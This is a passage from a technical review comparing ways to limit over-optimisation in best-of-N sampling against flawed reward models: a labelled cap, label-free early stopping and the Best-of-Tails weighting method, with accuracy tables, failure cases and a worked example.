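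Across the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points compared with the best of 32 (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68). On the six combinations with negative tail excess, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points. More than four-fifths of that gain came from four reward models whose best N was 1, which means it was best not to use them at all. As a check, Gui and colleagues included a deliberately crude scoring rule called NaiveVerbosityModel. It had negative tail excess on all five tasks, and a cap clearly helped on three of them.

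They compared the cap with a softer rule that keeps all 32 answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λu), where u is the answer's rank from 0 to 1. They tuned λ on the same labelled half. This rule did about as well as the cap, gaining 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on the six failures.

The trigger can fail to lower N when it should. When error is independent of capability, the highest scorers are never worse on average than the whole pool, so tail excess is negative only by chance. The trigger would then leave N at 32 even if heavy-tailed errors had put the best N at 5. It can also miss failures that do depend on capability. The earlier grader ranks answers perfectly, except that the 1% of answers it scores highest are worthless. The top eighth is still far better than average, so the trigger doesn't fire, although the best of 32 has an average capability of 0.70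 and the best of 10 has 0.81. Gui and colleagues also suggest a simpler rule, stopping at the first N where one more sample no longer improves accuracy on labelled answers. That rule would work in both cases if accuracy has a single peak and the developer has enough labels to locate it.

Labels are the main cost. Half of one task in this study is about 250 prompts and 8,000 answers, which are cheap to label if they are programs that a computer can check and very expensive to label if they are essays. The developer also needs new labels after switching to a different language model. The results don't justify any N above the number of answers labelled per prompt.

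### Stopping early without labels

Yano and colleagues try to find the stopping point from the scores alone. After at least 32 answers to a question, their algorithm fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores, treating the one with the higher mean as right answers and the other as wrong answers. If the distribution with the lower mean has the larger spread, the algorithm uses the fitted means and standard deviations to compute the crossover N*, roughly the number of answers beyond which a wrong one tends to score highest. It stops sampling once it has N* answers and picks the one with the highest score.

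The next table gives accuracy in per cent with a budget of 8,192 answers per problem. The last three accuracy columns cover only the cases where reward hacking occurred.

| Reward model | All cases, full budget | All cases, early stopping | Hacking cases, N = 32 | Hacking cases, full budget | Hacking cases, early stopping | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 28% |
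| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5 | 37.6 | 25.2 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5 | 39.4 | 15.7 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 32% |

The rule saves a fifth to a third of the compute with almost no loss of overall accuracy, which is good for a method without labels. It is less effective against reward hacking. In the hacking cases, it recovers only 29% to 44% of the accuracy lost between N = 32 and the full budget. Stopping at 32 would have worked much better in those cases, but doing so everywhere would have lowered overall accuracy by about 3 to 6 points.

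The algorithm can also mistake wrong answers for right ones. Yano and colleagues found that wrong answers had the higher average score in 11% of cases. If the wrong answers also have the larger spread, the rule never stops, and accuracy keeps falling. If the right answers have the larger spread, the rule stops before accuracy recovers, but only 1.4% of cases were of this kind. Requiring a gap of at least 1 between the average scores cuts that to 0.4% and keeps about four-fifths of the cases in which stopping should help.

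A more basic problem is that the two fitted distributions may not correspond to right and wrong answers. Most of the reward models gave scores with a long lower tail, even among right answers. A mixture fitted to such scores will tend to have a narrow upper part and a wide lower part, which is the pattern that makes the algorithm stop sampling. Power-law errors could cause the opposite mistake, because a few enormous scores would probably form a wide upper part. The algorithm would treat that part as the right answers and keep sampling.

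### Caution set by the tail of the scores

*Best-of-Tails* also works without labels, but it changes how the developer chooses among the answers rather than how many the developer generates. It has four steps.

1. Generate N answers and rescale their scores r to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Take the K highest scores, with K about √N, and average the logarithm of (1 − next-highest score)/(1 − r) over them. This is the Hill estimate κ.
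3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is typically the median of κ across prompts.
4. Pick an answer at random with probability proportional to [1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α−1)), where λ sets the overall strength of selection.

As κ goes from small to large, α rises from near 1 toward 2, and the weight changes from roughly e^(r/λ) to 1 + r/λ. For λ = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.9 is 55 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.5 under exponential weights, but only 1.7 times as likely under linear weights.

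Suppose κ₀ = 0.1 and the four highest scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.90, followed by 0.80. Then κ = 1.38 and α = 1.93. If the four highest are instead 0.52, 0.515, 0.51 and 0.505, followed by 0.50, then κ = 0.025 and α = 1.20. A higher α means more caution, so the method is more cautious when many answers score near the maximum possible than when few do.

In the paper's tests on mathematics and MMLU questions, accuracy typically rose and then fell with exponential weights, as it did with best-of-N, while purely linear weights levelled off early. The adaptive method usually reached a higher peak than linear weights without the later fall. A test on everyday requests, judged by a second reward model, gave a similar result.

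These results support adapting to each prompt, but the method isn't designed for power-law errors. Suppose scores have a power-law tail with exponent 3, and the developer sets the maximum at 100 to leave room for large errors. Among 1,024 answers, κ is typically about 0.02 and α about 1.1. The method moves toward exponential weights because extreme scores are rare, but under independent power-law errors those scores contain almost no information about capability. The estimate is also noisy for N below 50. Because κ₀ is a median, half of the prompts get an α above 1.5 however reliable the reward model is. Choosing λ, κ₀ and K well requires some validation, so the method probably still needs labels.

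### The methods on two kinds of error

The next table compares the simpler methods on two examples. The first is the pool with 10% good candidates and independent Student t errors. The second is the grader whose top 1% of answers are worthless, so its error depends on capability.

| Way of selecting | Independent error: chance of a good candidate | Dependent error: average capability |
|---|---|---|
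| Random pick | 10% | 0.49 |
| Best of 10 | 34% | 0.81 |
| Best of 1,000 | 17% | almost 0 |
| Random draw from the top 10% | 39% | 0.85 |
| Random draw from the top 1% | 26% | 0 |
| Best of 1,000 by the median of three tests | 62% | almost 0 if the tests share the flaw |

Clipping scores at the 90th percentile gives nearly the same results as drawing at random from the top 10%. Repeating the test is by far the best method when errors are independent, but it may not help at all when they are dependent. Selecting less hard helps in both examples, but the draw from the top 1% does badly because the chosen fraction matches the fraction of answers affected by the grader's flaw. The bound on harm still holds in that case, but it allows an ordinary loss of quality because answers with capability 0 are not as rare as disasters.

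A developer can't detect that second flaw from scores alone, because the scores would be the same whichever answers were worthless. Developers using early stopping or *Best-of-Tails* can therefore only guess at it from the shape of the scores, whereas a developer with labelled answers could see accuracy drop at the top of the ranking. It is still unclear how the label-free methods compare with a labelled cap in practice. Gui and colleagues could not include *Best-of-Tails* in their comparison because it requires scores rescaled to a known maximum, and their data had no known maximum.
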